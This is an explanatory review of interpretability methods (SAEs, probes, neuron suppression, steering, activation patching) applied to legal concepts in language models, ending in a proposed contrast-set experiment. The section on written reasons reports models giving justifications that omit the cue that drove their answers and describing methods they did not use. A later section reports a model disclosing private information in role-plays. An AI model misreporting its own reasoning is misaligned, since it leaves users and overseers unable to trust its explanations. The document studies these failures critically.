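Each number in an activation tends to respond to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to solve this by rewriting the activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, chosen from a large stock. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the formulas for the common "TopK" version:

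$$z=\text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first formula computes a strength for every feature, keeps the $K$ largest, and sets the others and any negative ones to zero. The second multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the activation $x$. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Another version replaces the limit of $K$ with a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths, which drives most of them to zero.

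Zhang and Ashley used SAEs that other researchers had trained without legal labels. The one for Qwen3-1.7B has 32,768 features, of which at most 100 are active for any token. For each factor, they ranked the features by how well each separated the training passages, then trained a new classifier on the best one or the best five. The table shows the average AUC over the 26 factors at the middle of the three layers.

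| Features used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at random | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| Best one | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Best five | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

One feature out of tens of thousands therefore carries most of the information needed to detect a typical factor. At the best layer, a single feature detected deception (F26) almost perfectly in all three models, but for F14 (the defendant used materials under confidentiality restrictions) the AUC was between 0.861 and 0.911. Using five features at the same layer raised the AUC for F14 to about 0.97.

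The random features are a weak baseline because most SAE features have nothing to do with trade secrets. Comparing the best feature with the best single word would be more informative. If the word "disassembled" alone detected reverse engineering about as well as the chosen feature, the feature might be little more than a detector for such words.

A classifier with an AUC of 0.95 might also produce many false alarms in practice, because only about 135 of the 3,961 test passages contain any given factor. At one cutoff, it might catch 85% of those passages and wrongly flag 10% of the rest, giving about 115 correct detections and 380 false alarms. Zhang and Ashley recommend that future work also report measures at a fixed cutoff.

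An SAE may not be the best tool for a concept that researchers can name in advance. Peng and colleagues review two large comparisons from 2025. In one, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better across 113 classification tasks than classifiers trained directly on activations. In the other, on 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat the SAE, including a linear probe and asking a language model. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. For example, an SAE might reveal that a legal model associates "software" with losing.

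### Could be reverse-engineered, or was?

In Qwen3-1.7B, the best single feature for F16 (the information could be learned by reverse engineering) is also the best one for F25 (the defendant actually reverse-engineered it). Zhang and Ashley suggest that this feature, number 20148 in layer 7, responds to both factors, which concern the same activity. Related factors also share features in the other two models. For example, the factors for information available from public sources and disclosure in a public forum share one feature.

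The difference between F16 and F25 matters in law because a defendant who steals the blueprints of a product that anyone could have taken apart can rely on F16 but not on F25. The shared feature's AUC of 0.951 for F25 does not show that it detects actual reverse engineering, since a feature that can't tell the two factors apart could score even higher.

The following calculation is this reference's own, not Zhang and Ashley's. About half of each factor's 217 to 324 passages are in the test set, so between about 110 and 160 test passages are about F16. They are among roughly 3,800 negative examples for F25, of which they make up 3 to 4%. Suppose a feature ranks every F25 passage above every unrelated one, but can't distinguish F25 from F16. It gets all comparisons with unrelated passages right and half of the comparisons with F16 passages. If F16 makes up 3.5% of the negatives, its AUC is

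$$0.965\times 1+0.035\times 0.5\approx 0.98$$

The next table adds two other features that also rank all the unrelated passages correctly.

| How the feature ranks F16 passages | AUC, F25 against F16 only | AUC, F25 against all negatives |
|---|---|---|
| All below F25 passages | 1 | 1 |
| No different from F25 passages | 0.5 | about 0.98 |
| All above F25 passages | 0 | about 0.965 |

Even a feature that gets every comparison between the two factors wrong could score above 0.951. The reported score therefore doesn't show whether the feature responds to what the defendant did or only to the subject of reverse engineering. The score for F16 doesn't show this either, because its negative examples exclude passages that imply F16. Those presumably include passages about F25, since a product that the defendant has reverse-engineered clearly can be reverse-engineered.

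The same arithmetic gives a more favourable result for the probes that use the full activation. Their AUC for F25 was at least 0.998, so errors on F16 passages can have lowered it by only about 0.002. Since those passages make up 3 to 4% of the comparisons, the probes must have ranked F25 above F16 in over 90% of such pairs. The full activations therefore encode the difference between "could be" and "was", even if the single feature doesn't. But the wording also reflects this difference, as in "could be taken apart" and "took apart". Measuring the feature on F25 and F16 passages alone would be a simple next step, because Zhang and Ashley have published their code and passages.

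### Features that follow a cue

Other work suggests that SAE features found by comparing two kinds of text often respond to cues. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected features that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, much as Zhang and Ashley selected features for factors. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text without any reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features. For the features that the inserted words did not activate, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that did activate them and paraphrases of reasoning that failed to. No feature met all the researchers' criteria for representing reasoning.

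They also give a mathematical reason why an SAE might favour cues. Suppose reasoning leaves two traces in an activation. A recurring word such as "wait" adds 1 along a single direction, while the rest of the reasoning adds 0.1 along each of 100 other directions. Both traces have the same overall length, since $\sqrt{100\times 0.1^2}=1$. In their idealised model of an SAE with a penalty $\lambda$, the best solution reduces each strength by $\lambda/2$, or sets it to zero if it is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.3$, the word's strength falls to 0.85 and the other 100 strengths all become zero.

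This argument applies to legal concepts only if they are spread out in the same way. But a model that represents "left unprotected" should reach a similar internal state from many different facts. That state would also be a stable direction, and an SAE could keep it as easily as it keeps a word.

Tests that insert words also need more care in law, because a phrase can add a legal fact. If we insert "the plaintiff left its formula unlocked" into a passage, a feature for F19 should become active. A fair test would insert the phrase without changing the plaintiff's position, as passage C does by applying the phrase to Teller's price list.

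The closest parallel to a test of legal concepts is a study of moral judgment. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) first found SAE features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. The moral prompts all ended in "is morally", so the features might have responded to the word "morally". The researchers therefore wrote new pairs of short phrases that differed in a moral standard, in another standard such as manners or prudence, or only in a descriptive quality. Five people who didn't know the study's purpose rated the pairs, and 227 passed. Each phrase appeared both with and without "morally".

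The features responded mostly to words such as "morally" and much less to what the phrase was about. With "morally" in the prompt, 12 of the 14 SAEs had more features separating moral standards from other standards than separating the other standards from each other. Without the word, only three did.

Yet the models could distinguish the standards. The researchers gave them five example sentences, then asked them to complete "[phrase] is a matter of". In at least 81% of cases, each model gave the highest probability to the standard the human raters had chosen. The researchers could also read the standard from the activations. So when an SAE reveals only a word detector, the model may still represent the concept elsewhere.

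Some features in legal text clearly correspond to a phrase. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) lists one for the exact words "Only the French text is authentic" in EU legal acts. It also lists one for a topic, animal health, but terms such as "veterinary" and the names of diseases would identify acts on that topic.

### Control tasks

A probe can also score well because it is flexible enough to learn the answers from almost any input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving probes a second task, the control task, with meaningless answers. The main task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so "court" might always count as a conjunction. A probe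 can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

They call the difference between the two accuracies "selectivity". The table compares a linear probe with a small neural network.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network did almost as well on nonsense as on grammar, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. This favours linear probes, although the linear probe also memorised a lot. Hewitt and Liang also found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity, perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present. The layer with the highest accuracy is therefore not necessarily the best place to look for a concept.

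*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need controls but criticises this control task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label. The best system for such a task just memorises each word's label, so the task is a poor imitation of a linguistic one.

Control tasks would not solve the problem with the CATO passages. If we labelled the passages at random, no probe could predict the labels of new passages, so the real probes would look highly selective, and so would the TF-IDF classifier. Control tasks help to show whether a result comes from the activations or from the probe's capacity to memorise, while a lexical baseline shows how well the wording alone predicts the labels.

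A control can also test for one suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes had a higher AUC in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A legal version could shuffle labels only among passages containing the same stock phrase. A probe that detected only the phrase would then have no advantage over its control.

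### Information that a model doesn't need

Even if a probe detects a concept rather than its wording, the model may not use that concept. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with small networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on past-tense sentences, so tense never varied and couldn't help those networks make the judgment.

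Probes could still tell past from present tense using these networks' activations, with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was about the same for networks trained on sentences in mixed tenses. Much of the information came from word vectors the networks were given before training. When the networks started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%.

A language model learns from varied text, so its activations probably contain a lot of information it doesn't use for a given legal answer. It might record that a company had no passwords because this helps predict the next sentence, but still judge the case by the tone of the description. Probes can't show whether the model uses the information they find, because they detect correlations rather than causes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this as one of two main difficulties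 with probes, along with the need for carefully chosen data.

Probes of legal concepts are still rare. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) notes that little interpretability research has examined reasoning outside mathematics. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) studies a related subject, privacy norms, which draw distinctions similar to those in privacy law. It starts from the theory that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the kind of information, who receives it and on what terms. For example, it is appropriate for Steve to tell his close friend Nancy a secret, but not for Nancy to pass it on to Bob.

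Researchers trained linear probes on 500 pairs of synthetic scenarios, one appropriate and one inappropriate, using four models with seven or eight billion parameters. The probes were nearly perfect on such scenarios, but better evidence about the concept comes from an existing benchmark with different texts, where the AUC reached 0.84. The researchers also subtracted the inappropriate scenario's activation from the appropriate one's in each pair. The single direction along which these differences varied most scored only 0.43 on the benchmark, while the top three directions together scored 0.77. A single direction may likewise fail to capture a legal concept that depends on several elements.

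The AUC on the benchmark rose from 0.56 in the early layers to 0.84 in the later ones. The researchers read the activation of the last token, which belongs to a fixed question at the end of every scenario. In the early layers, attention has moved little information from the rest of the text to that token. The AUC would therefore rise even if the later layers carried only information about which words the scenario contains, so the rise does not show that the models work out the norm gradually.

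The probes' success did not match the models' behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-plays, half of which called for keeping a secret. If all of these disclosures were in the half that called for secrecy, it failed in 85 of those 100 cases. The researchers conclude that the model represents the norm but doesn't act on it, and they try to correct this by steering its activations.

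However, the near-perfect probe scores come from prompts where the model had to make a judgment about privacy, while in the role-plays it had to reply in character. The model might therefore represent the norm only when it is prompted about privacy. Running the same probes on the role-plays would show whether information about the norm was present in the model's activations when it revealed the secret.

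## Does the model use what can be read from its activations?

Information can be present in a model's activations without affecting its answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows this with true and false statements, some of them negated. Linear probes distinguished the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models, which have only learned to continue text, did not use this information when they judged the same statements. The further training that turns a base model into an assistant fixed their answers.

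To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change something inside the model and see what happens to its answer. The table shows three ways to do this.

| Intervention | What the researcher does | What a changed answer shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | sets some neurons to zero | the model needed those neurons for its answer | what the neurons do |
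| Steering | adds a chosen direction to an activation | pushing the model that way can change its answer | whether the model normally relies on that direction |
| Activation patching | copies in an activation from a run on another text | the activation carries some difference between the texts that affects the answer | whether that difference is the legal concept, a word or the answer itself |

An unchanged answer is hard to interpret in all three cases, because another part of the model may do the same job.

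No preprint so far seems to report an experiment of this kind on a single legal concept, such as "security measures". Zhang and Ashley kept their language models fixed while they read the trade-secret factors. The closest legal evidence comes from a study that suppressed neurons and measured the effect on whole legal benchmarks.

### Suppressing neurons

Each layer of a model computes many intermediate numbers, which researchers call neurons. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, looked for the neurons that matter most in seven open models, using seven tasks. The three legal tasks are LexEval on Chinese law, CaseHOLD on US law (the task that Belew used) and LEXam, a set of Swiss university exams. The other four cover medicine (MedQA), physical common sense (PIQA), mathematics (GSM8K) and translation (WMT19). The legal,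 medical and common-sense questions are multiple choice.

For a question $x$ with the right answer $y$, the score of neuron $i$ is its activation times the gradient:

$$A_i=h_i\cdot\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

Here $h_i$ is the neuron's value and $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer. If a neuron has the value 2 and the gradient is 0.1, its score is 0.2, so setting it to zero should lower the probability by about 20 percentage points.

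This is only an estimate, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes. Suppose the probability rises until the neuron's activation reaches 1 and stays flat after that. At an activation of 2, the gradient and the score are both zero, even though switching the neuron off would lower the probability. Integrated gradients would handle this case better, but they take much more computation.

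Onami and colleagues averaged each neuron's score over a set of training questions and selected the top 0.5% (1,305 to 9,338 neurons, depending on the model). They set these neurons to zero while the model answered new questions. As a control, they suppressed the same number of random neurons.

### Scores below guessing

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of the tasks. Random guessing would score 20% on CaseHOLD, which has five options per question, and 50% on PIQA, which has two.

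| Model | CaseHOLD: intact | top 0.5% off | random off | PIQA: intact | top 0.5% off | random off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.8 | 0.2 | 65.0 | 78.8 | 0.0 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8 | 0.2 | 71.0 | 87.5 | 0.8 | 84.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.3 | 7.2 | 62.6 | 82.4 | 1.4 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.8 | 1.4 | 37.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.0 | 15.0 | 46.6 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 38.9 |
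| Olmo-3-7B | 48.8 | 4.2 | 60.8 | 73.3 | 2.3 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 83.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 |

Onami and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons are highly influential, which is clearly true of most models. But the scores are too low to show a loss of knowledge. Five models fell from over 70% to under 3% on PIQA, where a model with no knowledge of the physical world would still get about half of the questions right by guessing. To score under 3% by choosing options, a model would have to identify the right one nearly every time and then choose another. It is much more likely that the models stopped giving usable answers.

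The translation results support the same conclusion. With the top translation neurons turned off, six of the seven models scored below 1 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the correct translation. A model that had only become worse at translating would presumably still get some words right.

Some models had the same problem before the researchers suppressed anything. Gemma-4-E4B scored 0.8% on PIQA, and GPT-OSS-20B scored 5.0% on the medical questions. These scores probably measure how often the models answered in the expected form rather than their knowledge.

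The random control supports this reading. In the paper's results table, switching off random neurons often changed performance substantially, although the text describes it as "almost identical to the baseline". Of the 21 legal scores (seven models on three tasks), 12 changed by more than ten points, with ten rising and two falling. On the Swiss exams, Qwen3-8B rose from 14.2% to 43.6%, while Gemma-3-12B fell from 39.8% to 7.4%. Switching off random neurons can't add legal knowledge, so GPT-OSS-20B's rise from 20.0% to 46.6% on CaseHOLD must have another cause, such as a change in how it words its answers.

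The way the score works makes a mix-up between knowledge and answer format likely. If the right answer is a letter such as B, its probability is a product:

$$P(\text{right letter})=P(\text{any letter})\times P(\text{right letter}\mid\text{any letter})$$

Suppose a model answers a five-option legal question with a letter 90% of the time, and 70% of those letters are correct. Its overall accuracy is 63%. If we suppress neurons that help it answer with a letter, and it then does so only 10% of the time, accuracy falls to 7%. If we instead suppress its legal knowledge, it still answers with a letter 90% of the time but has to guess which one, and accuracy falls to 18%. Neurons for the answer format can therefore look more important for a legal task than neurons for law.

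Researchers could avoid this by scoring how much a neuron raises the right letter relative to the other letters. They could also report how often each model gave a valid answer.

### Legal neurons or multiple-choice neurons?

Onami and colleagues suggest that some legal neurons span jurisdictions. They base this on two observations.

If the selection were random, any two tasks would share about 0.5% of their selected neurons. The three legal tasks share relatively many in five of the seven models. The researchers also switched off the neurons selected for one task and tested the model on another (cross-suppression). In Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, they found what they call a weak tendency for the neurons of one legal task to affect the other two. In the two Qwen models, suppressing the neurons of one task brought performance on nearly all the tasks close to zero, so those neurons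 can't be specific to law.

In Llama-3.1-8B, 2,055 of the 5,570 selected neurons were shared by all seven tasks, although GPT-OSS-20B had none. When the researchers excluded these shared neurons, suppressing the remaining neurons selected for a task mostly lowered accuracy only on that task.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the claim about jurisdictions. If switching off the neurons for Chinese law leaves answers about American law largely unchanged, then the two jurisdictions don't share those neurons. Both findings can hold only if the joint effect on the legal tasks is small, as the phrase "weak tendency" suggests.

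Shared question format could also explain much of the overlap. In four models, the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and physical common sense, the two other multiple-choice tasks. A neuron that helps the model compare five options and name one would be useful for all three tasks. This explanation fits GPT-OSS-20B less well, because its legal neurons overlapped with those for mathematics and medicine, and its common-sense neurons overlapped with almost no others.

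There is independent evidence that models have parts devoted to answer format. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced the attention heads that models use to judge a text with either a rating or a category. For one judging task, it found 17 such heads. Only three evaluated the text for both formats, and many of the others prepared the answer in one format or the other.

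A fairer test would separate subject from format by suppressing the neurons selected on multiple-choice law questions while the model answers free-text legal questions and multiple-choice medical questions. Suppression should affect the legal answers if the neurons are specific to law, and the medical answers if they are specific to the multiple-choice format. Onami and colleagues used only multiple choice because there is no settled way to grade long legal answers, but short answers such as a sum of money or the name of an offence would be easy to grade.

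Even neurons that passed this test might respond to law in general. Legal exams in three countries all mention courts, parties and claims, so a neuron could help with all of them without responding to a specific concept such as "security measures".

### Steering along a feature

Steering is a better way to target a single concept, because the researcher chooses the direction. It replaces an activation $h$ with

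$$h'=h+c\,v$$

where $v$ is the direction and $c$ is the strength. One way to get $v$, which *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) uses, is to subtract the average activation on one set of examples from the average on another. For a legal concept, these could be passages in which a company protected its secret and passages in which it didn't. Another way is to use the direction of an SAE feature.

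Steering along one direction also moves the activation along other directions that point partly the same way. If two directions have length 1 and their dot product is 0.3, moving 10 units along one moves the activation 3 units along the other. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes how steering a feature with many close neighbours can push a model past the threshold for refusing a request at a much lower strength than steering an isolated feature. If a researcher steers a feature for "no security measures" and the verdict changes, a neighbouring feature for waived confidentiality might have caused the change.

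Another problem with SAE features is that their labels may not describe what they do to the output, because researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested this on Gemma 2. They gave each feature an input score, for how well the words that activate it match the words it is expected to promote, and an output score, for whether amplifying it promotes those words. Features rarely scored high on both.

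One feature in layer 8 responds strongly to the word "primary". When the researchers amplified it, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", rather than writing about primary things. A feature in layer 22 hardly depends on the word "hair" in the input. Amplifying it a little had no effect. At a moderate strength, the model continued "She saw" with a girl whose hair was a mess, and at a high strength it only repeated "hair".

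Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. Zhang and Ashley chose features for the legal factors by how they respond to passages, and the feature that F16 and F25 share in Qwen3-1.7B is in layer 7 of 28. If Qwen resembles Gemma in this respect, this feature may respond to passages about reverse engineering but have little direct effect on what the model writes.

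Arad and colleagues report that steering worked two to three times better once they discarded features with low output scores, but that figure compares their results with another group's published scores. In their own runs, discarding those features raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored above 1.07 in the published results. The output score is high when a feature makes the model write certain words, so it could miss features that matter for law. For example, a feature for "unprotected" should change the verdict on a company's claim, and it could do that without making the word "unprotected" more likely.

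The effect of steering a feature can also depend on how strongly it is steered. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that was most active when the model generated statements that it had no personal thoughts or emotions. They labelled the feature "AI self-disclaimer" and steered it while asking the model questions such as "Are you sentient?"

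| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Amplifying the feature made disclaimers less common, and the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. If the feature produced disclaimers, they should have stayed at least as common as before. But at +500, only 12 of the 96 answers were free of repetitive phrasing, so much of the change may come from steering damaging the model's output. A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result, with nearly all answers still fluent at a strength of −200. Disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, and the model referred to itself as "we" in every answer, up from 6% before steering.

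Such clean switches may be uncommon. The researchers screened the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen and found no other coherent one. They also found that random directions of the same size changed what the model wrote. A legal steering experiment would therefore need a random control, because a verdict that changes under any large intervention reveals little about the concept.

Removing a feature can also have different effects in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same SAE feature across many texts and compared how the model's predictions changed. Few features had a consistent effect. The effects were more orderly for features for facts, such as which country a city is in, than for features for operations, such as copying or applying a rule in the prompt. One of the rule tasks used made-up words,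 much like the statute about drunes and morps. Given that every "storpist" is a "stopin", the model should conclude that a new storpist is a stopin.

We should expect the same of a legal concept if it works as a link. Removing the "unprotected" feature should change "no trade secret" to "trade secret" in one question and raise the damages in another. Inconsistent effects on particular words are therefore not evidence against a feature being a legal concept. It is better to test whether each answer changes as the rule requires.

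### Copying an activation into another run

Activation patching uses activations that the model has produced itself, so it doesn't require a direction or a strength. With passages A and C about Norvale, it works like this:

1. Run the model on passage A, ask whether Norvale left its formula unprotected, and save the activations. The answer should be yes.
2. Run it on passage C with the same question. The answer should be no.
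3. Run it on C again, but replace the activation of one token at one layer with the saved one from A.
4. Check whether the answer changes to yes, and repeat this for other tokens and layers.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the usual version of activation patching, which uses one text that leads the model to the right answer and an altered text that makes it fail. Researchers copy an activation from the run on the first text into the run on the second. If this restores the right answer, the activation carries information that the model needs.

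A and C contain the same words, so a state that records only the presence of "shared drive" would be the same in both runs, and copying it would change nothing. But the copied activation might just contain the answer "yes". To check this, we could ask in the run on C whether Norvale kept its formula *protected*, which the model would normally answer with yes. Copying an activation that carries "unprotected" should change the answer to no, while copying one that carries "yes" should not change it.

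The layer where researchers intervene also affects what a test can show. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) studied questions about what causes what. Probes could read the direction of causation with an accuracy of at least 0.94, and models were nearly always right when choosing between A and B, but they often went wrong when answering yes or no. For 42 counterintuitive questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly, the researchers copied in activations from questions it had answered correctly. This had a much larger effect than steering along an average direction. So if steering fails, the model may still use the information in a form that a single direction doesn't capture. However, the researchers copied in the activations at the last layer, just before the model produces its answer, so they may partly have copied in a "yes" or "no".

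Patching can also show where in a text the model gets its answer from. Laubrock copied activations between a base model and its assistant version while both read the same statement. From the middle layers on, repairing the answers depended on the tokens after the statement, such as those of the question. In earlier layers, the statement's own tokens also contributed, strongly in one of the four models. A probe on the statement may therefore detect stored information about whether it is true, while the model's answer depends on what information reaches the later tokens. The same could be true of the probes for legal factors, which averaged the activations over the passage.

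### Copying words and copying meanings

Feucht and colleagues' work on copying is an example of a convincing intervention. They identified two groups of attention heads in the same model, one that copies text token by token and one that copies whole words. These are a general example of a lexical route and a conceptual route.

Feucht and colleagues found the whole-word heads by patching. They gave the model a string of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and then the same random string again. In a second prompt, they replaced the first half with other random tokens, so that the model had nothing to copy. They then copied the output of one head from the first prompt into the second, just before the "w", and measured how much this raised the probability of "ax":

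$$\text{score}=\text{average of }\big[P(\text{ax}\mid\text{patched})-P(\text{ax}\mid\text{not patched})\big]$$

The average covers 1,024 words and names. "Ax" comes one step after the token the model is about to predict, so a head that raises the probability of "Ax" probably encodes the whole word. When the researchers used random tokens instead of real words, the largest effects were at most a third as large.

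They then tested whether these heads carry a word's meaning or its spelling. Llama-2-7b had to translate the Spanish word for "child" into Italian in one prompt, and a different word from Japanese into Chinese in another. When the researchers copied the output of the top 80 heads from the Spanish prompt into the Japanese one, the model wrote the Chinese word for "child". That word appears nowhere in the Spanish prompt, so the heads must have passed on something more abstract than spelling.

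Copying a different set of heads, which carry information about the task, had the opposite effect. The model kept translating the same word but switched to the other prompt's output language. Together, the two interventions show that the model handles the word's meaning and the output language at least partly separately.

A legal version of this experiment would copy activations between passages that state the same kind of fact in different words, and test whether the model's answer follows the legal fact. But these heads carry the meanings of words and names, which are simpler than legal concepts. "Child" and its Chinese translation mean the same thing, whereas a shared drive without access controls and a formula that anyone in the building can read are different facts that only a legal rule puts in the same category. The experiment shows that models can separate meaning from wording, which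 makes a conceptual route for law more plausible but doesn't show that one exists.

### Why written reasons aren't proof

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a lawyer can check whether it names the right elements and applies them to the right facts. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this text is not enough to explain an answer. For the reasoning to be faithful, the conclusion must depend on its steps, and the text must not leave out any important cause.

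Models often fail the last condition. In a study by Turpin and colleagues that Barez and colleagues review, the right answer to every example question was in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for new questions, and accuracy fell by up to 36%. The models wrote detailed justifications for the wrong answers and never mentioned the position. Newer models have a similar weakness. When researchers slipped a suggested answer into the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other researchers, cited by Barez and colleagues, warn that such tests can overstate the problem, since a model may leave out a hint and still describe the rest of its reasoning correctly.

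A model can also describe a method that it didn't use. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up roughly what numbers of that size add up to. When asked how it got the answer, it described the carrying method taught in school. Similarly, a model could find against Norvale because of the phrase "shared drive" and then write a paragraph about reasonable steps because legal judgments contain such paragraphs.

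A model's written reasons can still influence its answer, and researchers can test this by changing those reasons. If a model has written that Norvale failed to protect its formula, we can replace the sentence with its opposite and let the model continue. If the verdict stays the same, that sentence was not the reason for it. Resampling sentences in the synthetic criminal cases was a test of this kind.

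If the verdict changes, the model relied on its own sentence, but we still don't know why it wrote that sentence. On passage A, a model would write that the formula was unprotected whether it followed the phrase or applied the concept, and it would then draw the right conclusion from that sentence.

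## How can a single experiment separate concept from wording?

Only B and C of the four Norvale passages separate the usual phrase from the legal fact. A researcher can use sets like this one to test a model's answers, then its activations, and finally whether changing the activations changes the answers. The example results below are illustrative.

### Step 1: Write 100 sets of four passages

Each set needs two companies with one document each, one description of safe storage, and two of careless storage, one usual and one unusual. The plaintiff is careless in A and B, and the other company is careless in C and D. All four passages should be the same length. The Norvale passages are, because the two descriptions of careless storage, "on a shared drive with no access controls" and "where anyone in the building could read it", are both eight words long.

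The passages that Zhang and Ashley published can supply the usual phrases. An experimenter can train a classifier that uses only word counts to recognise F19 in these passages, then use it to score descriptions of carelessness. Those with high scores serve as the usual descriptions, and those with low scores as the unusual ones.

This design extends the contrast sets described in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020). Experts edit a test item slightly, usually so that the right answer changes while any superficial cues stay in place. BERT judged 93.8% of the original film reviews in one dataset correctly, but only 84.2% of the edited ones. The researchers scored 94.3% and 93.9%, so the edits had not made the reviews harder for people. BERT is an old model, but the comparison with people is worth copying, because if law students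 also fail on C, the passage may just be confusing.

The sets should vary so that simple rules don't work. The other company should come first in half of them. In some, the plaintiff's name should stand next to the other company's description, as in "Norvale, whose supplier Teller kept its price list on a shared drive with no access controls, kept its paint formula in a locked safe." Otherwise a program could pass by checking only the words just after "Norvale". The careless acts should also vary, for example unlocked cabinets, unescorted visitors and missing confidentiality agreements. If every set were about open storage, a model could pass using the everyday idea of leaving something in view.

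End every passage with the same neutral sentence, such as "The dispute is now in court." Steps 4 to 6 depend on it.

Two lawyers then label all 400 passages in random order, without seeing the intended answers. Since half of the answers are yes, two people guessing would agree about 50% of the time, so 80% agreement would be only about 30 percentage points above chance. If the lawyers disagree about any passage, the researchers rewrite or drop the whole set it belongs to.

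A language model can suggest companies and storage arrangements, but it should not decide the labels. The researcher also should not select passages by how models perform on them. Keeping passages that a model gets wrong tailors the test to that model's particular weaknesses, which is why Gardner and colleagues wrote their examples without using a model. Keeping only passages on which several models agree may remove the cases in which wording misleads. Gardner and colleagues' editors took one to three minutes per item on most datasets and 15 minutes on the slowest. At those rates, 400 passages would take between 7 and 100 hours.

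### Step 2: Check that word counts fail

Train a classifier that counts single words on A and D from some of the sets, and test it on B and C from the others. It should get nearly everything wrong. Since A and C get the same score, as do B and D, a classifier that ranks A above D must also rank C above B. On the same test sets,

$$\text{AUC}(B\text{ against }C)=1-\text{AUC}(A\text{ against }D)$$

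A perfect score on A and D therefore means an AUC of 0 on B and C. If the AUC is higher than this formula predicts, the vocabulary doesn't match. A second classifier should also count pairs of neighbouring words. If it does well on B and C, its highest-weighted pairs show which sentence patterns need more variation.

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why a word-count baseline is necessary. The researchers trained probes to detect what a request to an AI assistant requires, such as outside information or an action that changes something. They also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One asks how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists, which sounds like a question about live inventory, although the request itself states the number. On the requests meant to mislead about whether the assistant had to change something, a classifier using only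 word counts was still right 79% of the time. The wording was therefore not very misleading for that classifier, which the researchers could see only because they ran the baseline.

### Step 3: Score the answers

An experimenter can ask the model whether the plaintiff left its document unprotected, and report accuracy separately for each kind of passage. The last row describes an invented model.

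| System | A | B | C | D | Overall | Sets with all four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
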